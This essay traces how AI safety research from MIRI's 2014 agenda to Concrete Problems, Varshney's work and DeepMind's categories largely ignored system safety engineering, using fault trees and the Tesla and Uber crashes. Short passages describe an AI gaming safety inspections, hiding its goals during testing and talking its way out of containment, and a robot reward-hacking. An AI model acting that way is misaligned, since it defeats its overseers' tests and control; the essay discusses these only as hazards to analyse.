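$$P(F) = P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(F \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C).$$

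Formal verification raises $P(C)$, the probability that a design is correct, but does not change $P(F \mid C)$, the probability that a correct design fails. Suppose a proof raises $P(C)$ from 0.9 to 0.99. If a correct design fails once in 1,000 uses and an incorrect one fails once in ten, the chance of failure falls from about 1.1% to 0.2%. But if the surroundings are so unpredictable that a correct design fails half the time and an incorrect one 60% of the time, the chance of failure only falls from 51% to 50.1%. The value of a proof therefore depends on how well engineers understand the system's surroundings, which they might understand poorly for an advanced AI.

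Roger Schell, a retired Air Force colonel, had been the founding deputy director of the US National Computer Security Center. In MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Muehlhauser asked him for cases of people starting work on a security problem a decade or two before it became urgent. Schell agreed that the confinement problem was one, and said that military researchers had been working on it before Butler Lampson named it. He also gave two commercial examples: the makers of the Multics operating system built in security decades before most customers wanted it, and Intel added similar protections to its chips. Neither company earned much from the investment.

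Schell recommended working on problems unsolved for decades, such as detecting trap doors in hardware. He also wanted researchers to build reference implementations (working, secure versions of common components), because research without an implementation can't show whether an idea is sound.

Ridgway had written safety cases for motorway systems, but in MIRI's *John Ridgway on safety-critical systems*, Muehlhauser mostly asked him about philosophy and cognitive science, and whether other safety engineers took an interest in them. Ridgway complained that they didn't. He said his colleagues drew elaborate fault trees and filled them with probabilities that "experts" had guessed. He thought this might be reasonable for parts that wear out at a known rate, but that analysts of complex or adaptive software are often uncertain even about how uncertain to be.

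This was good advice about what safety engineering lacked. It also meant that in MIRI's only interview with a system safety engineer, the AI researcher asked what safety engineers could learn from fields he already knew.

Fox was more willing to name a method, and said in MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* that a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) would probably be enough for simple household robots. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design asking what would happen if each flow or action were greater, smaller, later or reversed. But Fox did not believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a general AI, because it would face hazards its designers could not foresee. Klein and Fox, two of the specialists most familiar with high-assurance work, had both told MIRI that their methods did not extend to the systems it cared about.

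### "Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering"

MIRI set out its own position in an August 2014 essay. It divided safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations, into two kinds. Verification-directed research looks for ways to become more confident that a complex system matches its specification, including better tools for inspecting AI systems and program synthesis, in which software generates code from a specification. Requirements-directed research tries to work out what the specification should be by building simplified mathematical models of agents that behave well and seeing where the models fail.

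MIRI chose mostly requirements-directed research, and a safety engineer who remembered the Mars Polar Lander could agree with much of that choice. But STPA, a hazard analysis method, also produces requirements, since it ends with constraints that the design has to satisfy. The essay lists model-building, value learning, and checks such as tripwires under requirements, but it doesn't list hazard analysis.

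Muehlhauser knew of this alternative. When he interviewed Schell in June 2014, he listed eight things that software safety experts consider promising:

- formal verification;
- program synthesis;
- simplex architectures;
- verified libraries and compilers;
- formal validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one;
- projects that build secure systems from scratch;
- "systems-based approaches like Leveson (2012)";
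- tools that make high-assurance methods easier to use.

All of the eight except Leveson's appear in the August essay, on which Muehlhauser gave feedback. Perhaps MIRI judged that nobody could apply her methods without a real system and organisation to study, but the essay doesn't discuss this. Her omission is better evidence than a bare gap in a bibliography, because someone at MIRI had at least heard of her work two months earlier.

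The essay cites 22 works. Two count as system safety: a paper by Hinchman and colleagues on flight-critical Air Force systems and Rushby's paper on safety cases. Eight more are on adjacent engineering, including the interviews with Klein and Schell. This is a much higher share than in Yampolskiy and Fox's list.

MIRI used these sources mainly to show how hard the problem was. It cited Menzies and Pecheur's 2005 survey of ways to verify and validate AI for the point that adaptive programs often behave unexpectedly, and Hinchman and colleagues for the claim that nobody can fully test an autonomous system that reacts to many features of its surroundings. One passage it quotes describes hazard analysis in a way that would mislead a reader new to the term, as a judgement that a system "appears to be safe" after some amount of testing. Engineers do a hazard analysis before testing and use it to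 decide what to test.

MIRI cites Rushby in half a sentence, as a source on "epistemic doubt", meaning doubt about whether people have understood the system and its surroundings correctly. This counts as a borrowed concept at most. MIRI did not describe a safety case or suggest writing one, although Klein had recommended Rushby's paper and Ridgway had written safety cases for a living.

MIRI also read Schell rather generously when it cited him for a few "success cases" of early security research, to show that work on a distant problem can pay off. Schell had said he did not expect to find many examples, and that even the few he knew of were not notable for having solved the problem when it arrived.

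### MIRI's reasons for preferring mathematics

MIRI chose mathematics partly because it looked less crowded. Many groups were working on formal verification, while the theory of safe general agents had no established open problems, journals or supervisors. Looking for a less crowded field was a sensible way for an institute with one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 to choose where to do new research. But crowding is no reason to avoid borrowing from a field, since other people have already done the hard work there. Hazard analysis was also just as attractive by this standard, because hardly anyone was applying it to advanced AI either.

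MIRI also expected mathematics to give a better understanding of the whole problem. Nobody knew in 2014 how an AI would eventually be built, but abstract models don't depend on those details. The approach had some success with Löb's theorem, where it revealed an obstacle that engineers would have been unlikely to find by inspecting existing programs. However, a model can leave out something that turns out to matter. The leading AI systems a decade later were large neural networks, which nobody had designed to approve their successors by formal proof. Schell had warned against this sort of mismatch in his advice about implementations, although no general AI existed in which MIRI could have implemented anything.

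The last reason was that a general AI could create hazards outside the ordinary categories of software failure. MIRI's example was a program that concludes it will achieve its goals better if it passes safety inspections, and so behaves in whatever way looks safest. An FMEA of the program's parts would probably overlook this. But MIRI compared AGI only with conventional software design. Security researchers like Schell had spent their careers on intelligent adversaries, and STPA analysts examine what happens when a controller receives false feedback, which is roughly the deceived inspectors' situation. It is harder to say whether these methods would work against a system that plans its deceptions, and nothing in the essay suggests that MIRI had tried them.

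I think the argument from understanding is the strongest of the three, at least for 2014.

It is a reason for MIRI to do mathematics, but not to skip a hazard analysis, which a small team could have drafted in a few weeks.

### The agenda and the research guide as reading lists

MIRI released its technical agenda on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Nate Soares, a former software engineer, wrote the agenda with Benja Fallenstein, who had a degree in mathematics and had modelled human and animal behaviour at Bristol University. MIRI had hired both that April.

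*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) claimed that for safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first". It compared AI to chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle search the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea before they could understand why a practical shortcut worked. A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), asked only that "certain theoretical insights" come first.

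The revised agenda also explains why it omits program verification, a whole engineering field. Soares and Fallenstein call verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they leave it out mainly because "a vibrant community" already studies it. That makes sense for a list of research problems, but newcomers also used the agenda to learn what the field was about, and they would see little of the engineering that Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial.

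From the introduction to the start of the discussion of decision theory, the first version cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Shannon, Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction, and philosophers of decision such as David Lewis, but no work on system safety. Yet one of its examples would suit a system safety textbook. Researchers used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, and it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A safety engineer would say that the researchers had drawn the system's boundary too tightly. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing is not enough, and that designers need a formal understanding of what problem a system should solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Engineers writing a safety case have to answer much the same questions, using evidence where no proof is available.

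MIRI's research guide, also from 2014, took students through the topics and papers behind each part of the agenda. The textbooks it lists cover subjects such as set theory, logic and probability. Students need these subjects to work on Löb's theorem, but they would not learn from the textbooks how to trace the causes of a hazard.

The part of the agenda nearest to safety engineering was error tolerance, the design of agents that let people correct mistakes. When it reviewed its work in 2015, MIRI reported less progress on this than it had expected. It reported more progress than expected on logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements one can't yet prove) and naturalized induction (how an agent learns about a world that contains it).

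### Barrett and Baum's fault trees

Two researchers outside MIRI, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, did apply a method from safety engineering to superintelligence. Barrett had a doctorate in engineering and public policy, and Baum had studied electrical engineering before taking a doctorate in geography. They worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank they had founded. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses fault trees to show which combinations of events could lead a self-improving AI to cause a catastrophe, and influence diagrams to show where people could intervene.

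A simplified branch, with fewer conditions than theirs, might have as its top event $U$ a superintelligence that acts on unsafe goals. This happens if the designers specify the wrong goals ($E$) or build the right ones in incorrectly ($V$), and containment also fails ($R$):

$$U = (E \lor V) \land R.$$

The smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, called minimal cut sets, are $E$ with $R$ and $V$ with $R$. MIRI's requirements-directed research would make $E$ less likely, formal verification would make $V$ less likely, and work on confinement would make $R$ less likely. In this tree, MIRI's choice implies either that $E$ is the most likely of these failures or that it is the one a small institute can do the most about, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

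Assigning probabilities is much harder. If experts' estimates for both $E \lor V$ and $R$ range from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of $U$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.81, even assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, because an AI good at deceiving people might hide its goals during testing and then talk its way out of containment. Ridgway's complaint about guessed probabilities applies here. The diagram is still useful without numbers, since it shows which safeguards a single failure could defeat.

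Barrett and Baum's paper counts as a method citation, which was unusual at the time, though their system was hypothetical and each "basic event" is as broad as a whole analysis of an infusion pump. Few people followed their approach. Barrett and Baum used the model again in 2017, with Yampolskiy, to locate a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions. This amounts to a fault tree with one AND gate, but he did not present it as one.

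*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still has a footnote explaining what a fault tree is. It describes more recent analyses of AI catastrophe, such as those by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as structured accounts of how harm could occur, but says they are difficult to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to accept.

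## 2015–2018: Machine learning researchers define AI accidents in their own terms

Many of the machine learning researchers who joined the field from about 2015 wanted problems they could study on existing systems. Google announced a list of such problems on 22 June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system can do harm that its makers didn't intend, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

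### The authors and their definition of an accident

Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, had worked on speech recognition. Chris Olah had no degree and was known for blog posts explaining neural networks with diagrams. Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley had studied mathematics and were working towards doctorates in computer science. John Schulman was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Dan Mané was a software engineer at Google. None of the six had trained in safety engineering. Steinhardt had come closest, since in 2012 he and the roboticist Russ Tedrake had published a way to verify that a system subject to random disturbances stays within a given region.

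In a conversation with Seth Baum, who had recently published the fault trees of superintelligence with Barrett, Amodei explained how he had come to the subject. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the conversation online as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). Amodei had noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a human on clean recordings of American speakers but terrible on accented or noisy speech. He had also seen Google's photo software label black people as gorillas. Reinforcement learning worried him more because it lets software act on the world directly.

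So he "did what any researcher does" and searched the literature, by which he meant the machine learning literature. He found a fair amount of relevant work, scattered among groups that had little to do with one another. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he found thought-provoking but too far from any system he could test, and he wanted to write something in between. Neither he nor Baum brought up safety engineering, although Baum had used one of its methods and talked about his time among engineers. Baum recalled that when he raised the social effects of their research, the engineers told him that was nice and to get back to work.

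Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a situation in which a designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective function, which is the formula that scores the system's behaviour. They may have the right one but be unable to afford to evaluate it often. Or the objective may be fine, and the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. The five problems follow from this:

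- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to move a box.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
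- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean factories, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Leveson and Thomas start instead from whether a loss has happened, regardless of what the designer intended. A harm that a company foresaw and accepted could be an accident under their approach but might not be one under Amodei and colleagues' definition, because nobody found the result unexpected. The 2016 definition also leads an investigator to look first at the objective function and the training data.

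"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does share one idea with Leveson's view of accidents, which is that they can happen when no part has failed. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes has no broken parts and is maximizing its reward function as designed. Working from machine learning, Amodei and colleagues had described the kind of accident that Leveson criticized older engineering methods for missing.

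### Familiar safeguards

Amodei and colleagues also proposed remedies and, much as a safety engineer would, asked how several of them could go wrong. To stop the robot from breaking things, its designers could give it a penalty that grows with $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had stayed passive. This penalty is also flawed, because suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

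Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. Roughly, empowerment is the number of bits that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to its future surroundings. An agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment, so it would be penalised very little.

Amodei and colleagues also suggest combining several reward functions, since a system is less likely to cheat all of them at once. They warn that some bad behaviour might still affect all the rewards in a correlated way. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and have procedures for finding the shared cause, but Amodei and colleagues do not use the term or the procedures.

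Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that its designers can program to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, overriding its learned controller. This is close to the simplex architecture that Klein had suggested to MIRI. Amodei and colleagues think it works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They want general methods for avoiding dangerous exploration because a system that runs a power grid could fail in far too many ways to list.

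Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about general AI, and the same answer applies to it. A grid's operators can list the states they must avoid, such as an overloaded line, without knowing every route to them. Amodei and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss letting a system explore freely inside a region known to be safe. They don't discuss how the designers would find that region's limits, which for a power grid would require a hazard analysis.

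"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to recommending failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in a sentence that has no citation. It says that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or "careful consideration by designers of the individual failure modes" of each deployed system. Engineers had been using FMEA to consider failure modes in this way for more than sixty years.

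### The 170 references

| Class | References | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and other AI | 93 | Image recognition, game playing, surveys of safe exploration |
| Earlier writing on AI risk | 29 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Armstrong, MIRI |
| Adjacent engineering | 17 | Nine works on control theory or formal verification, eight on the security and privacy of machine learning |
| Statistics, econometrics and operations research | 17 | Causal inference, hypothesis testing, robust planning |
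| Philosophy and social science | 13 | Fairness, employment, law |
| System safety | 0 | |
| Other | 1 | A recording of someone running their own code inside *Super Mario World* |

Another reader might classify a dozen of these differently, mostly by moving them between machine learning and neighbouring fields. The best candidate for system safety is probably Michèle Basseville's 1988 survey of methods for detecting sudden changes in signals, which engineers use to find faults in machinery. Reclassifying it would raise the system safety count from zero to one.

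A single entry in the reference list can mean little. Amodei and colleagues support a point about an econometric technique by citing "Networks and economic life", a handbook chapter about how firms and people do business through their connections. Presumably somebody picked the wrong entry from a reference database. The chapter is the only work in the list from organisational sociology, a field to which Perrow and Vaughan had contributed two well-known books on accidents.

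Right after defining an accident, Amodei and colleagues remark that designers get harmful and unexpected results in almost any engineering discipline, and that the issue may be particularly important in AI. The only source they cite for this is a blog post by Steinhardt.

In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people for feedback or discussion, none of them a well-known safety engineer. Most were machine learning researchers. The others included the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a grant-making organisation.

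### Why they set aside aircraft collision avoidance

Near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues briefly describe other communities interested in AI safety. One paragraph is about researchers who study "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls physical equipment. Its examples of their work are an "impressive and successful effort" to formally verify the entire federal system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and algorithms for controlling traffic. All three papers cited came from the group of André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

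This description is rather generous. In one of the papers, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out conditions under which the next-generation collision avoidance system's advice would be safe, and proved them correct. They then compared the system's actual advice with these conditions and found cases where the two conflicted. A safety engineer would count finding these conflicts as a success too, because they showed the designers where to look.

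Amodei and colleagues give one reason for not taking the work further: it had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. That was true in 2016, when nobody could write a specification for "recognises pedestrians", let alone prove that a network with millions of parameters met it.

However, this is a reason to set aside formal verification and has little bearing on the rest of safety engineering. An analyst doesn't need a proof about a neural network to ask what happens if it misses a pedestrian, who would notice, and how long they would have to react. If anything, those questions matter more when nobody can verify the network. Amodei and colleagues treated one technique as if it were everything engineers knew about the safety of physical systems. Someone coming from AI could easily have got the same impression from MIRI's interviews.

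### Varshney starts from engineering

Five months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Kush Varshney, a machine learning researcher at IBM, took his definitions from safety engineering. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), he asked what "safe" means for power plants and highways, and then whether standard machine learning could provide that kind of safety. Varshney had trained as an electrical engineer and, like Amodei, was not a safety specialist.

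Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough, so a badly compressed video doesn't count. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because people lack information they could in principle obtain.

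Machine learning deals with the first of these and mostly ignores the second. A training algorithm looks for a function $h$ that makes the average loss small:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X), Y)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the input, such as a patient's test results, $Y$ is the right answer, and $L$ measures how wrong the prediction $h(X)$ is. Since nobody knows the true distribution of $X$ and $Y$, the algorithm minimises the average of $L$ over its training examples. Varshney points out that these examples may come from different conditions than those in which people will use the system, or may contain no rare cases. A good average over millions of predictions also doesn't guarantee good predictions for a doctor who uses the system on a handful of patients. And $L$ usually measures the size of an error without regard to its effect on people.

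He therefore distinguishes applications such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentencing, where safety matters, from ones such as choosing which news story to show, where a low average error is enough. For the serious applications, he took four strategies from a 2008 article by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship's builders use a gas other than hydrogen. Varshney's equivalents are models that people can interpret, and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome.
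- **Safety reserves** are spare strength, like that of a beam that can carry more than its expected load. Varshney's equivalent is a model that performs acceptably under the worst plausible conditions.
- **Safe fail** means that a system remains safe when it stops working, like a fuse. A model can decline to make a prediction and pass the case to a person.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core system, such as training, warnings and audits. Varshney suggests software that guides inexperienced users, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

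The mathematics of safety reserves shows how much a concept can change on the way from one discipline to another. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown conditions of use and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk that any model could achieve under them. Varshney would choose $h$ to keep one of these two quantities small:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big).$$

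Suppose a diagnostic model will be used at a city hospital, where the best achievable error rate is 2%, and at a rural one, where it is 10%. Model M has error rates of 2% and 18%, and model N has 4% and 12%. If nine in ten patients are in the city, M makes fewer errors on average, 3.6% against 4.8%. M's error rate is also at most 1.8 times the best achievable rate, while N's is as much as twice that rate. But N is never more than two percentage points above the best achievable rate, while M is eight points above it at the rural hospital. The designer has to decide which comparison matters, because the formulas don't determine it.

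A bridge engineer's safety factor measures how much a structure can withstand before it fails, so it should be large. Varshney's ratio should be as small as possible, because it measures how much worse a model is than the ideal one, which decision theorists call regret. The analogy for inherently safe design is also loose. An airship without hydrogen can't have a hydrogen fire, but an interpretable model can still contain a dangerous rule that people miss if they don't read the model carefully.

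Varshney's discussion of safe fail is the most useful for an engineer. A model usually declines to answer when an input lies close to the boundary between two categories. That works where there is plenty of training data, but where there is almost none, the boundary may be more or less arbitrary, and an unusual patient could fall far from it and get a confident wrong answer. Varshney advises always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

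Three of Varshney's 20 references are to system safety: the article by Möller and Hansson, a handbook chapter by Möller on the concepts of risk and safety, and a 2010 work on engineering safety-critical systems. Möller and Hansson are philosophers who specialise in risk, so even these engineering ideas reached Varshney partly through philosophy. The citations to them are concept citations. The four strategies are kinds of protection and don't include a procedure for finding out what to protect against. Varshney says his list is incomplete. He also leaves for later the distinction between nominal safety, which means meeting the rules, and substantive safety, which is how a system performs over the years.

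Varshney agreed with Amodei and colleagues on much of the substance. They all worried about data that differ from the training data, and wanted a system to recognise such cases and ask a person. Unlike *Concrete Problems*, though, Varshney's paper cited work in a safety engineering journal.

People who built physical systems adopted his strategies. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (October 2016), which he wrote with Homa Alemzadeh, applied them to cyber-physical systems. Alemzadeh had studied accident reports on surgical robots. He and Alemzadeh added that explaining a complex model after training does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

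*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also follows the four strategies. Its authors considered inherently safe AI a long way off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins. By "safety margin" they meant the gap between a model's performance in training and on the road. This is a third meaning of the term, and again a smaller margin is better. Amodei and colleagues did not cite Varshney, and neither did the main survey of AGI safety, published two years after their paper.

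### The Tesla and Uber crashes

On 7 May 2016, about six weeks before Google announced *Concrete Problems*, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe (2024) used the two crashes to test the 2016 framework in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They had written the paper for a workshop several years earlier, before Dobbe's introduction to system safety for AI readers.

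Press reports focused on the technology. Tesla's system had not distinguished the lorry's white side from the sky, and Uber's had not identified a pedestrian outside a crossing. Raji and Dobbe turned instead to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated both crashes.

The Tesla driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But he had come to rely on Autopilot and didn't react. Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention by monitoring how they handled the steering wheel, which the NTSB found "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". Human factors researchers had been studying such overreliance for decades, and Raji and Dobbe cite a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley.

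The operator of Uber's car was supposed to watch the road but was looking at a phone. Uber had anticipated this possibility too, and its managers could review recordings of operators' behaviour, but "they rarely did so". The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash, though Raji and Dobbe make the company's culture sound like the board's whole explanation. The board listed the company's failings, including inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, as contributing factors, and said they all resulted from its safety culture. In the Florida crash, the board also blamed the lorry driver for not giving way.

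Both crashes meet the 2016 definition of an accident, but only if one reads "unexpected" loosely. Uber employed operators because it expected its software to make mistakes. The five problems describe the crashes less well. A researcher could classify the failure to see a white lorry against a bright sky as distributional shift, and better vision would probably have saved the driver. But none of the five covers managers who don't look at their recordings. An analyst using STPA would have drawn those managers as controllers and asked what would happen if they never acted on the feedback they received.

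Raji and Dobbe's other examples support their argument less consistently. Their example of side effects is Netflix, which released viewing data for a competition to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. The case shows that a system can benefit one group while harming another, and that the word "unexpected" can exclude harms a company is prepared to accept.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, a system for recommending cancer treatments, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws kept patient records out of reach. It could not adjust its lung cancer advice when a new drug was approved after a trial with only four lung cancer patients. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down as a result, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for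 the shutdown, so by their dates the shutdown came first. By their own account, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients, which makes it a weak example of an accident.

Three problems and a few chosen cases show that an investigator using only the five problems would have missed much of what the NTSB found, but they can't show how often AI accidents have organisational causes.

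Amodei and colleagues could reasonably reply that they were proposing research, not explaining accidents. Amodei told Baum that theirs was "more kind of an agenda paper". In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems long-term research questions and "minor issues today". Machine learning researchers can work on vision systems that recognise unfamiliar scenes, even though they can't fix Uber's management. Two crashes from 2016 and 2018 would also be an unfair test of a forecast about later, more autonomous systems.

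This answers the charge that the five problems are wrong. It doesn't fully answer the charge that they are incomplete, because Amodei and colleagues offered a general definition of an accident and called for a "unified approach" to preventing harm. They also wrote that people had handled many current safety problems with ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules. They expected machine learning to control industrial processes and health systems, where engineers had long since replaced such fixes with systematic methods. Raji and Dobbe report that other researchers began to use the five problems as a classification of accidents, which left those researchers without terms for the kinds of accidents the agenda had omitted.

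### What newcomers read next

Two years after *Concrete Problems*, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the field for new researchers. Marcus Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and Tom Everitt was writing his doctorate on AGI safety at the same university. The extended version of the review has 210 references, ranging from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* to a computer game about paperclips, but none is about system safety. The shorter conference version lists 33 works, and none of those is about system safety either.

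The nearest reference is to Reluplex, a method for proving facts about neural networks that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. They tried it on networks for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. So within about a year of *Concrete Problems*, researchers had begun to bring formal verification from collision avoidance into machine learning. But the networks had only 300 nodes each, far fewer than those used for image recognition.

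Everitt and colleagues also warn that the biggest safety problem may be one that nobody has thought of, because people will then take no precautions against it. They cite an essay by Yudkowsky on the security mindset as a guide to the right attitude. Engineers developed hazard analysis largely to find problems that nobody has thought of yet, so a reference to it would have helped readers who accepted the warning. The survey covers technical standards, but it cites a new international committee on AI rather than the existing standards for safety-critical equipment.

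Reading lists guided newcomers in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research* leaves out safe exploration, distributional shift and interpretability, which its compiler considered less neglected. For those topics it refers readers to *Concrete Problems* or to a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. On safe exploration, *Concrete Problems* covers reinforcement learning at length but not the practice of test pilots, who take a new aircraft a little faster on each flight, after engineers have analysed the hazards of the next step.

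CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* rates each work's priority from 1 to 5. Its background section covers probability theory, logic, theoretical computer science and game theory, much as MIRI's research guide had done. The course AGI Safety Fundamentals started in 2021 with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. The weekly topics for its discussion groups included misaligned goals, learning from human feedback and AI governance, but not hazard analysis.

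### DeepMind's "assurance"

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, produced the other widely used classification of the period, which had two categories in 2017. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of simple test environments in which an agent sees its reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers want. If the reward and the hidden score differ, the problem is one of specification. If they are the same and the agent still behaves badly, the problem is one of robustness. The standard is the designer's intention, as in *Concrete Problems*, but the hidden score let the researchers compute how well an agent met it.

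In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added assurance as a third category, in the first post on a new DeepMind blog. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the blog on LessWrong and quoted their plan to fit future posts into the three categories. The organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, also adopted the categories. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the workshop description, defines assurance as "monitoring, understanding and controlling system activity before and during its operation".

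Safety engineers use "assurance" differently, to mean justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work of justifying that confidence to somebody who may disagree. For the infusion pump, assurance in DeepMind's sense would include the battery alarm, a record of the doses and a way to stop the motor. In the engineers' sense, it would be the argument, backed by test results, that the alarm sounds early enough for a nurse to arrive. The two senses are related, because a tool that lets people see inside a neural network could supply evidence for a safety case. But DeepMind's category doesn't include a safety claim for that evidence to support or a standard for how much evidence is enough.

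The difference matters most in deciding who checks for safety. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli compared AI safety to building bridges. According to the interview's introduction, nobody hands responsibility to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because keeping the bridge up is central to the whole design. In his conversation with Amodei, Baum had attributed a similar remark to Stuart Russell. The comparison is a good argument against leaving safety to a separate team at the end of a project. But Britain also requires an independent organisation to check the design of its most complex road bridges, because the designers may have overlooked something.

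In a 2021 brief, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used DeepMind's three categories of robustness, assurance and specification to explain AI safety to policymakers. The brief describes the field as concerned with technical solutions. It sets aside how to fit AI into existing systems and how to train the people who operate it, though it says both deserve substantial attention. Uber's operator and Tesla's driver would have come under those two topics.

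## 2016–2023: Trained safety engineers work on machine learning in other venues

Safety engineers routinely study problems such as an inattentive Uber operator or an overconfident Tesla driver, and by the late 2010s a number of them were studying machine learning. They worked mainly at universities, carmakers and defence companies, and few worked in AI safety organisations.

### How few there were

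Nobody seems to have published a count of the safety engineers in AI safety, whether from staff lists, fellowship cohorts, job advertisements or surveys of researchers' training. One can count only the small groups whose names are on record. None of the seven main writers before 2013 had trained in safety engineering. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, none of whom had trained in it either. Of the 68 outside specialists MIRI interviewed in 2013 and 2014, one was a trained safety engineer. That share is probably higher than on a typical AI safety team at the time, because MIRI was looking for outsiders and asked many of them about high-assurance systems.

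The counts all support the same conclusion, but these groups are too small and unusual to yield a meaningful percentage. There were exceptions, such as Heidy Khlaaf, who led a hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex.

### Workshops in common

The two communities met in January 2019 at SafeAI, a workshop in Honolulu hosted by the AAAI conference, a large general meeting on AI. One of the workshop's organisers was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) lists a keynote on "assured autonomy" by Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and reports 22 papers. The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2019) have one session on AI and AGI safety and another on automated driving.

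Safety engineers had heard about it in advance, because in October 2018 Gleirscher (*CfP*, 2018), a visiting researcher in high-integrity systems at the University of York, forwarded the call for papers to a system safety mailing list.

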